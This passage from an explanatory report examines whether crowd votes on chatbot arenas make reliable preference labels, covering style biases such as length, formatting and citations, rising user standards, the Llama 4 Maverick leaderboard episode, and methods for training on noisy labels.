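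The selection of votes and models could also matter. Chiang and colleagues drew their sample at random from battles between models of unequal strength, whereas Surge doesn't say how it chose its votes or which models were compared. Surge's review criticises Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, and by then many leading models were closer in strength than GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B had been. Even careful judges disagree more often when the models are closer.

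Stricter fact-checking is a less convincing explanation. The graduate students who served as Chiang and colleagues' experts also checked facts with a search engine, and they still agreed with about three-quarters of the votes. Fact-checking could make a larger difference if Surge's reviewers treated any false statement as decisive, while the graduate students weighed it against the rest of the answer.

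Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Surge sells the professional alternative to free votes and every study in the first table comes from people who helped build the platform they were checking. The academic studies still deserve more weight, because they describe their judges and most of them report how often those judges agreed with one another. An independent review of a random sample, with ties reported separately, would be better evidence than any of them.

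### The limits of an expert who did not write the prompt

Experts don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time, or 59% when their original preference had been slight. SciArena's trained researchers were much more consistent, making the same choice 94% of the time after at least two weeks, perhaps because they knew the subject and had a clearer idea of what a good answer required.

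Some expert choices are also easy to change. When a judge disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the judge GPT-4's reasoning. The judges found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. A user who had disagreed with a judge's first choice might well have agreed with the revised one.

A more serious problem is that experts can all be wrong for the same reason, as in the coffee example. This violates the assumption that their mistakes are independent.

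A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that users choose the right answer 90% of the time. Experts are also right 90% of the time on 85% of prompts, but the other 15% depend on something only the user knows, and on those each expert is wrong 90% of the time. Experts would then agree with one another on 82% of pairs and with users on 72%. The formula would use these rates to estimate an accuracy of 90% for experts and 78% for users, when in fact experts are right 78% of the time and users 90%.

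In Arena's Llama comparisons, experts also agreed closely with one another and less often with users. Hidden intent probably isn't the main reason, since Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to users' mistakes, but agreement rates alone can't rule it out. None of these studies asked the original users to explain the votes that experts rejected, which would be a way to test for it.

Mistakes that users and experts share make both groups look more accurate than they are. If both tend to choose the longer answer when it is no better, they will agree on many wrong labels, and researchers who compare users' votes with expert labels will count them as correct.

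## What moves users' votes besides correctness

Agreement rates can't show whether users' mistakes are random or systematic, and collecting more labels helps only if the mistakes are random. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer. If mistakes are random, the votes will split about evenly, and a reward model will give both answers about the same score. If 60% of users pick the longer answer because its length impresses them, a million votes will still split 60 to 40, and the reward model will learn to favour length.

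Researchers look for influences on votes besides correctness by measuring features of the answers, such as length, in a large set of votes and checking which are associated with winning. The results are hard to interpret because a longer answer may win by looking thorough or by containing something the user needed.

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method that Arena calls style control. LMSYS was the research group that ran Arena at the time. In the ordinary ranking, the gap between two models' scores fixes how often one beats the other. Style control adds a term for each of four style features:

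P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

For each comparison, the z's measure how much longer A's answer is than B's and how many more headers, lists and bold passages it has. Each γ (gamma) measures how strongly one of these differences is associated with winning. The calculation estimates the γ's and the models' scores together.

LMSYS computes each z by dividing the difference between the two answers' feature values by their sum, so z measures relative difference. For length, answers of 500 and 520 tokens give a z of about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give about 0.33. LMSYS then puts all four features on a common scale so that their γ's can be compared.

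The calculation can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the length of its answers varies from prompt to prompt. If a model beats the same opponent more often when its answer is unusually long, the calculation attributes some of those wins to length.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249. A one-unit difference in length would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The γ's for lists, headers and bold text were all 0.031 or less. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the γ for lists rose to 0.111, so users seem to have favored answers with lists largely because those answers were longer.

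An adjusted score predicts how often a model would win if its answers matched its opponent's in length and formatting. Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between their unadjusted scores. If the wordy model's answers are always one unit longer, length accounts for 0.25 of that gap. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 54% at equal length.

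In August 2024, style control moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. This doesn't prove that Grok-2-mini's original rank was undeserved. LMSYS points out that working through a reasoning problem step by step may make an answer both longer and better. Style control would then remove some of the credit for good reasoning. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, where the results are hard to interpret for the same reason.

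### Formatting, length and vocabulary in French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested more features on Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They used 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner, and measured each answer as it stood when the user voted. Besides formatting and length, they measured readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words.

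The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) rise when it exceeds the other answer by one standard deviation in a feature. All estimates control for which model wrote each answer.

| Feature | Measured alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27% | +19% | +11% |
| Headers | +22% | +9% | +7% |
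| Lists | +17% | +7% | +2% |
| Emoji | +9% | +4% | +3% |
| Length | – | – | +8% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +17% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together, so the estimate for a feature measured alone includes some of the others' effects. In the last column, the figure for lists could be due to chance. The remaining effects are modest. An 11% rise in the odds means that the answer with more bold text wins about 53% of the time instead of 50%.

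Vocabulary had the most stable effect, and it barely depends on an answer's length. Users can see bold text at a glance, but they have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary. The effect is therefore some evidence that users don't only skim, although varied vocabulary could also be a sign that an answer is more specific.

Voters on Compar:IA showed no preference for either side of the screen, and the answer in the first position won 49.9% of the time. But when Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in 2026, votes in those comparisons favoured the left-hand answer. People who visit a site to compare answers may be less prone to this bias than people who came for an answer and were shown a comparison.

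Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations. In the full model, it raised the odds by 16% when users voted after a single exchange, but by only 3% when they voted after several. Users may rely less on formatting once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. However, users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. To find out whether the adjusted ranking was better, Zilinskas and colleagues compared it with the results of capability tests that don't use votes. If style misleads voters, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to those results.

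Adjusting the ranking didn't bring it closer to results on capability tests. The original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.64. Correlations with six other tests also fell slightly after the formatting adjustment. All of these changes could be due to chance, since each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models. The Epoch comparison also left out some of the models that moved furthest. On Compar:IA's live site, for example, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st, but that model wasn't matched to the Epoch index.

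The capability tests are also an imperfect standard, because they measure skills such as mathematics and coding that many users' prompts don't require. Still, these results provide no evidence that adjusting for style makes a ranking more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings with and without the style adjustment, because the data fit two explanations equally well. Formatting may sway voters regardless of content, or better models may organise their answers better.

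### Llama 4 Maverick

A ranking that rewards style also gives companies a reason to build models that write in that style. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's launch announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". This version reached second place, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

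Meta entered an experimental version of its model on LMArena, which was different from the version people could download. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said that Meta should have made clear it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, and that the standard version ranked 32nd.

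heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customized models, and that the entry's name did include the word "Experimental". Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

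The gap between 2nd and 32nd place suggests that a company can gain a lot by tuning a model to win votes. The standard version did reasonably well on tests that don't depend on votes. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time. It's unclear how much of the gap came from style, because Meta may have changed other things too. Small differences in score can also move a model many places in the ranking when other models have similar scores.

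### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation is useful if the cited page supports the claim, but users can't tell whether it does without opening the page. Miroyan and colleagues found that in votes on chatbots that search the web, answers with more citations won more often (γ = 0.21). They measured this by adding the number of citations to the Bradley-Terry formula, as LMSYS had done with length.

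They then examined about 800 conversations in more detail. A language model split each answer into separate claims and checked whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Supporting citations were associated with winning the user's vote (γ = 0.29), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant ones (γ = 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. In the irrelevant cases, the chatbot had sometimes cited a loosely related page or made a claim that differed slightly from its source.

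If users had been checking the sources, irrelevant citations should have helped much less than supporting ones. The figures are nearly equal, so users seem to have been counting citations instead. But an answer that makes more claims will tend to have more citations of every kind, and users may have liked the additional claims. Miroyan and colleagues describe their results as correlations only, though they were concerned enough about the effect to hide citations when they tested a search chatbot against an ordinary one on Arena's main site.

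Answers were also more likely to win if they cited technical sites, community blogs or social media, and more likely to lose if they cited Wikipedia. The researchers looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too out of date for questions about current events. If so, users had good reason to vote against those answers.

### How accuracy compares with style

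Style effects are hard to judge without knowing how much correctness matters to the same voters. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates both from 128,317 English-language comparisons on Arena. An AI model, GLM 5.2, scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, with instructions to ignore style, length and tone.

Fradkin and colleagues then fitted a model of how users choose between answers. Like style control, the model gives each feature a weight, but it also lets the weights vary by user and prompt. Accuracy had the largest effect on users' choices. The table shows how often a user with average tastes would choose one answer over another that differs in only one feature.

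| Difference between the answers | Average user picks the first | How users vary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 instead of 3 | 73% | 16% of users give accuracy no weight |
| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | 57% | As above |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% | 9% prefer shorter answers |
| Contains a table | 54% | 42% prefer no table |
| Contains emoji | 52% | 46% prefer no emoji |

Serious errors lose an answer far more votes than small ones. Judging by the published range of lengths, an answer one standard deviation longer than another is roughly three times as long. That extra length would offset a drop in accuracy from 10 to 7, so the average user would choose the longer, slightly flawed answer a little more than half of the time. Offsetting a drop from 7 to 3 would take an answer about 20 times as long.

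Style therefore matters most when two answers are about equally accurate, which is common. Among comparisons that ended in a win or a tie, the AI judge gave both answers the same score roughly four times in ten. Equally accurate answers will be more common with stronger chatbots, if both answers are usually right.

Fradkin and colleagues estimated that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, but they did not identify individual users who do so. They treated each vote as independent and inferred how tastes vary from the overall pattern of choices. They also assumed that no user prefers less accurate answers. When they dropped that assumption, the data fitted just as well with 10% of users mildly preferring less accurate answers. Such a preference seems unlikely, and the result may reflect errors in the accuracy scores.

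Those scores are fairly rough. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put 81% of answers in the same accuracy group (low, middling or high) as the first, but it moved more than half of the middling answers to another group. Random scoring errors make accuracy look less important than it is, because some votes that seem to go against the more accurate answer were really votes for it. Accuracy can also look more important than it is. If the AI judge rates confident falsehoods as accurate and voters believe them too, the model will count votes for those answers as votes for accuracy.

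Tailoring the choice of answer to each user's tastes helped considerably in a simulation. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that chooses among ten models' answers to each prompt, and compared it with always showing the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample. The service won 54% of the time when it chose the answer that would suit the average user, 60% when it learned the individual user's tastes from 40 of their past comparisons, and 65% when it knew those tastes fully.

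These win rates are predictions from the fitted model, and no user voted on the service's choices. They also depend on users' tastes, such as a liking for tables, staying the same from week to week. Arena's data include few votes linked to the same person, so some of the apparent differences between users could be changes in one person's taste from prompt to prompt.

Tastes that differ in this way look like random error when a company pools everyone's labels. Many users want a table and nearly as many want to avoid one, but the resulting 54% win rate for tables looks as if users hardly care. As with the coffee answers, a reward model would learn only the average preference, and the trained chatbot would give tables to both groups.

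Telling the chatbot about a user's tastes worked at least as well as choosing among ten models, with a predicted win rate of 68%. Much of this gain came from adding links for simulated users who liked them. Fradkin and colleagues note that their model doesn't account for whether a link works, so a broken link could raise the predicted win rate as much as a working one.

### Paid annotators share some of these biases

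Hired annotators can also be swayed by style. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid workers on Prolific to judge summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models of the time. One group marked specific errors in each text, and another rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

The researchers then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. The workers gave too little weight to factual errors even though they were paying attention, as they gave a lower rating to a text that belonged to a different prompt more than 97% of the time.

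In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. The workers didn't see these instructions. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 texts for each type of error and compared their results with the workers'. Overall, the workers missed factual errors, and they missed more when the text was assertive. They even thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

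The researchers' own marks are not a perfect standard, and the models they tested are very old. The result also comes from crowdworkers who had only brief instructions. The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference had several pages of guidelines and could look facts up, and Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-motivated annotators would be less prone to these errors.

### Rising standards

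Users' standards can also change over time, which creates a different kind of systematic error. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only comparisons between fixed model versions, so the models could not have become worse between votes.

For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. Fourteen pairs received enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

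A shift toward harder questions seems to explain little of the rise. The rise was almost as large (1.57 points a month) after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts. It also appeared on easy English prompts and in the periods between changes to the site's design.

Individual voters became harsher too. Among voters whom the site could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Voters who arrived later were harsher on the same models from their first recorded vote. People had probably got used to better chatbots, although the data can't show whether they expected more or were reading more closely. The site identified voters by network address, which more than one person may share.

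Users' choices between the two answers changed much less than their use of "both are bad". In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of votes with a clear winner showed no trend. The stronger model's share had fallen in 2023, but those months account for only 8% of the votes.

A simple model explains the difference. Suppose a voter rates two answers 6 and 5 out of 10, and rejects both if neither reaches her minimum standard. With a standard of 4, she picks the first answer. If her standard rises to 7, she votes "both are bad", although neither answer has changed. If the site makes her choose one, she picks the first whatever her standard is, because she rates it higher.

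This adds to the case for pairwise labels over absolute ratings such as thumbs up and thumbs down. A user may give a thumbs-down in 2024 to an answer they would have accepted in 2023, so a company that pools ratings from both years mixes two standards. It can correct for this by keeping some unchanged models in use as a reference. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes they had measured on other models, the average rise for a given model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

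Pairwise labels don't protect against a taste for style, because a preference for long answers raises the user's opinion of only the longer answer. The stronger of two models could keep winning the same share of votes year after year even if part of its advantage had always come from length.

### When a taste for style is an error

Some users prefer a table because it helps them find the figure they need. Their preference is reasonable, and a chatbot that gives them tables serves them better. Other users want a true answer and choose a confident one because its tone makes it sound true. If that answer is false, they have voted for something they didn't want.

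One way to tell mistakes from matters of taste is to ask whether the user would make the same choice if she knew what she had missed. Someone who likes tables or emoji would still want them, so that preference is a matter of taste. A preference for assertive errors or irrelevant citations is a mistake by this test, because few people would stand by a vote for a statement once they knew it was false, or be impressed by a citation after finding nothing relevant on the cited page.

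Length is harder to classify because padding wastes the reader's time, but a longer answer may also be more complete. Users seem to distinguish between these cases to some extent rather than simply equating length with quality, though some may still reward padding. Miroyan and colleagues found that the effect of length was less than half as strong for simple factual questions (γ = 0.16) as for all prompts together (γ = 0.33). On Compar:IA, additional length raised the odds of winning by 45% when the answers were fairly short, but by only 6% when they were already long.

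Bold text may also help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which highlighting and similar cues helped people learn from teaching materials. Chatbot users may likewise be looking for the main point, although they aren't studying from a textbook. Bold text misleads them only if they take it as evidence that the point is correct.

A company that removes every effect of style from its labels will discard some real preferences, but if it removes none, it will train its chatbot to pad its answers and cite too much. Votes alone can't show which effects to remove. Zilinskas and colleagues propose showing users the same content with and without formatting, which would test whether formatting changes votes, but not whether users are wrong to let it. To test that, the company would have to point out the padding or the irrelevant citation after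 the vote and ask whether the user still preferred the same answer.

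## How careless labels affect reward models and preference training

Distracted clicks average out over enough labels, but they still weaken what a model learns and raise the number of labels it needs.

### The arithmetic of random error

Suppose careful people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but the average user has an attentiveness of 0.6, which is equivalent to choosing at random for 40% of pairs. Users would then choose A in 80% of their careful judgements and half of their random ones, so its observed share would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%.

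Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a share p corresponds to a score gap of ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). That is 1.39 for 80% but only 0.75 for 68%. The reward model still puts A first, but by about half as much as it should. Clear preferences shrink the most:

| Careful people who prefer A | Observed share | Gap from careful labels | Gap from observed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
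| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Smaller reward gaps matter because training balances reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty strength of 1, a gap of 1.39 makes the ideal chatbot multiply the starting model's odds of A over B by 4, while a gap of 0.75 multiplies them by about 2. A company can partly compensate by weakening the penalty.

Random error also makes preferences harder to detect. If people had no preference, A's share of n labels would vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. A true share of 80% is 30 points above an even split, which equals two standard errors after about 11 labels. A share of 68% is only 18 points above and needs about 31 labels, which is (30 ÷ 18)², or 2.8, times as many. In general, an attentiveness of η multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/η². Few prompts get 31 labels, but a reward model can learn the same preference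 from many similar pairs.

When users are inattentive but unbiased, more labels make it clearer which answer is preferred, although the gap still converges on 0.75 rather than 1.39. More labels make the wrong answer more likely to win if users share a bias that reverses the preference. Suppose careful people prefer a short answer 55% of the time. If users have an attentiveness of 0.6 and no bias, the short answer's share falls to 53%. It wins a majority 73% of the time with about 100 labels and almost always with 10,000. If users are instead attentive but biased toward length, and this lowers the short answer's share to 45%, the wrong answer wins a majority 84% of the time with about 100 labels and almost always with 10,000.

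How carelessness is spread across users also matters. An average attentiveness of 0.6 could mean that half of the users are fully attentive and half have an attentiveness of 0.2. By the 1/η² rule, 1,000 labels from the whole group are worth 360 careful ones, but the 500 from attentive users are worth 500 on their own. Discarding the careless users' labels would therefore help, which is why Cai and Li's filter can improve training while shrinking the dataset. Keeping those labels at a fifth of the weight would be slightly better, giving the equivalent of 520 careful labels.

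### Experiments with reversed labels

Researchers usually simulate careless labelling by reversing a fixed share of the labels in an existing dataset. For example, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses rates of 20% and 40%. An attentiveness of 0.6 corresponds to reversing 20% of the labels, because 40% of the choices are random and half of those match the careful choice anyway.

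Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B using DPO and two related methods, with 0% to 50% of the labels reversed. The model had to learn which statements fit a given behaviour, such as a desire to remove safety precautions. This is simpler than comparing two full answers.

The damage depended on how differently the model represented the two kinds of statement internally. When the representations were far apart, accuracy fell little until the error rate was fairly high, but when they were closer together, it soon began to fall almost linearly. An instruction-tuned version of the model was the most robust, and a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model was the least robust. In simulations with 200 to 2,000 labels, larger datasets tolerated more errors.

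Im and Li also tested noise that mainly affects close calls, by dividing the true score gap by an uncertainty factor before drawing the label. With a factor of 2, an 80% preference falls to 67%, about the same as if 20% of labels were reversed. A 99% preference falls only to 91%, whereas reversing 20% of labels would lower it to 79%. This noise is closer to how people behave if they read quickly but still notice an obviously bad answer. Accuracy followed much the same pattern as with reversed labels.

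In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences from Anthropic, with up to half of the labels reversed. Wu measured both accuracy and the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. For the smaller model, which has 86 million parameters, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the gap halved when about 16% were reversed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at about 33%. As in the arithmetic above, wrong labels shrink the gap sooner than they change the order of the answers, so a developer who checks only accuracy may miss the damage.

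Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. The damaged models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers to choose from, because the highest score in a larger set tends to be higher, so a developer could not detect the problem from those scores.

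Random errors may also increase a model's bias. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed. The model favoured longer answers even though labels that are half wrong contain no information about quality.

Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the original labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. If 25% are wrong, reversing 20% of the labels at random would bring the error rate to 35%, rather than the 20% it would be if the original labels were all correct. Wrong labels in the test data also make losses in accuracy look smaller. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong and those errors are unrelated to the model's, a drop of one percentage point in measured accuracy means a drop of two points in real accuracy.

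### Errors that follow a pattern

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random errors with errors that depend on answer length, using HH-RLHF and the language model Pythia-2.8B. The table shows how often the trained model ranked a pair correctly. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed to withstand noise by giving less weight to labels that fit poorly with the model's other evidence.

| Labels reversed | DPO, random errors | DPO, length-dependent errors | Dr. DPO, random errors | Dr. DPO, length-dependent errors |
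|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

With DPO, reversing 10% of the labels according to length did more harm than reversing 40% at random. Dr. DPO worked well with random errors and with a few length-dependent ones. With more length-dependent errors, it did worse than ordinary DPO and even worse than random guessing, probably because the correct labels look like the outliers once the length pattern is strong enough. DPO's accuracy was lower with 10% length-dependent errors than with 20%, which suggests that chance also affected the results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

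Wu found another case in which it mattered more which labels were wrong than how many. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is surprising, because a single wrong label changes the scores more on an easy pair than on a close one. But Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group, which teaches the model a consistent wrong rule about such pairs, whereas a user choosing at random would label half of them correctly.

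People may also be only weakly attached to their choices. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to compare answers and explain their choices, and four times per person presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps. When they missed one, their explanations were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write. Asking voters for reasons, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for Arena, might therefore reveal less than hoped about how carefully they voted.

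### Training on real disagreement

Reversing labels cannot reproduce the mixture of carelessness, honest disagreement and bias in real labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* tests its method on real labels, using two datasets in which several hired annotators judged each pair. The method estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives disputed pairs less weight in training. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, the pair gets about 58% of the weight of a pair on which all five agree.

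The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts where a language model judges the answers. The model's win rate before preference training was 36.9%. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference.

| Dataset | Training method | Win rate, all annotators equal | Win rate, weighted by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% |
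| MultiPref | SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 6.1% | 26.1% |

Preference training on HelpSteer2 made the model slightly worse with DPO and drastically worse with SimPO. The researchers think SimPO is especially sensitive to ambiguous labels. They had no clean version of the same data to compare against, so it isn't clear how much of the decline came from inconsistent labels rather than other features of the dataset or the training settings. HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its annotators, so the method had to treat all judgements at the same position in the list as one person's.

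Reliability weighting didn't help everywhere. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO's win rate on MultiPref fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

### Robust DPO

Robust DPO corrects for random errors without finding out which labels are wrong. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same probability ε (epsilon) of being reversed, and replace DPO's loss with this one:

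corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the opposite label) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the true label is B and the model gives B a probability of 73%. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for the label B and 1.31 for the label A. If ε is 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. When 80% of such labels are correct, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for a clean label. Each label, right or wrong, affects training more than in ordinary DPO, but there are enough correct labels to cancel the error on average.

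In the opening example, the correction turns the observed 68% back into 80% and restores the gap of 1.39, but it can't restore the lost information. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that training with the correction needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as training on clean data, which is the same factor of 2.8 when ε is 0.2.

Conservative DPO, an older method, adds the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident in every label, which limits the harm from wrong labels but shrinks the gap further.

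To test the correction, the team trained GPT-2-large to complete film reviews in a positive tone and reversed 40% of the labels. A separate model scored the reviews from 0 to 1 for positive tone. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.99 with clean labels, 0.88 with ordinary DPO on the noisy labels, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO. A version for reward models with reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. The test favored the method because the researchers had chosen the error rate and kept only pairs with a clear difference in tone.

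The true error rate of real data is unknown. On HH-RLHF, the researchers tried assumed error rates (ε) from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. Robust DPO then improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51% over the starting model, against 46% for ordinary DPO. But 0.1, or 10%, is well below the 25% or more that others have estimated for this dataset. The held-out labels contain errors too, so the value that scores best on them may not be the true error rate.

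A wrong guess for ε can do real harm. In the opening example, the true ε is 0.2. If the company assumes 0.1, the correction turns the observed 68% into 72.5%, which is too low but still an improvement. If it assumes 0.3, the result is 95%, and the score gap becomes 2.94 instead of the correct 1.39. At 0.32 or above, the corrected share reaches 100% or more, and training pushes the two scores apart without limit.

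A single error rate is also unrealistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, so one ε will correct too much on some pairs and too little on others. A company that had estimated each user's attentiveness could at least set each user's error rate to (1 − η)/2. None of these settings would correct a shared preference for longer answers, because the formula assumes that errors favour neither answer.

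### Comparing user feedback with AI labels

The most direct test of whether user labels make good training data would be to collect labels from users, professionals and AI for the same prompts and answers, then train the same model on each set of labels. The noise experiments instead change the labels in one dataset at a time. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer by comparing data based on users' complaints with data labelled by AI.

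The team started with WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT models, and used GPT-4 to find follow-up messages that showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. About 13% of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations contained such a message. When a user complained about an answer, that answer became the rejected one. GPT-4 summarized what the user seemed to want and wrote a preferred answer to match. In another version, the model in training wrote both answers. For the AI-labelled data, the team used prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 chose the better answer without user feedback.

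The team trained three small models on both versions of each dataset and compared the results on four measures, for 24 comparisons in total. Models trained on the data based on complaints scored higher in 19 of them, including all six on Arena-Hard, where the margin ranged from 0.3 to 6.9 percentage points. On AlpacaEval 2, another test judged by a language model, models trained on AI labels scored higher in three of the six comparisons, but in only one after a correction for length.

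These results favour user feedback, but the two datasets also had different prompts. WildFeedback's prompts were real multi-turn conversations, which may have helped regardless of the feedback. The users never saw the preferred answers, so the pairs record what users disliked and GPT-4's prediction of what they would have liked. The study doesn't test comparison-mode clicks or Arena votes.

### Learning from what users write next

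Unlike a pairwise label, a follow-up message responds to a single answer, and the user can explain in it what was wrong. She may also write it after trying the answer, for example to report that the code crashed, whereas in comparison mode she is asked to choose beforehand. She can also add a fact that her prompt left out. If the woman who asked about coffee replies that she has high blood pressure, the training data will contain the reason for her preference, which a click on the shorter answer would not have recorded.

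However, this signal is harder to interpret, because a new message may be a complaint, a change of mind or the next question. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in 109 conversations by hand. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. GPT-4o-mini correctly classified only 55% of the messages as praise, complaint or neither.

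They then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They took conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset collected by the Arena site. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints, using either the prompt alone or the prompt and the complaint. They trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench uses longer and more complex requests from real users.

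| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, prompt alone | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, prompt alone | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Including the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench in three of four cases but lowered them on WildBench in all four. Vicuna fell below its original WildBench score of 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely. Much of the improvement in the other cases came from imitating a stronger model. Training on that model's answers to randomly chosen prompts worked slightly better on WildBench than using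 prompts that had drawn complaints.

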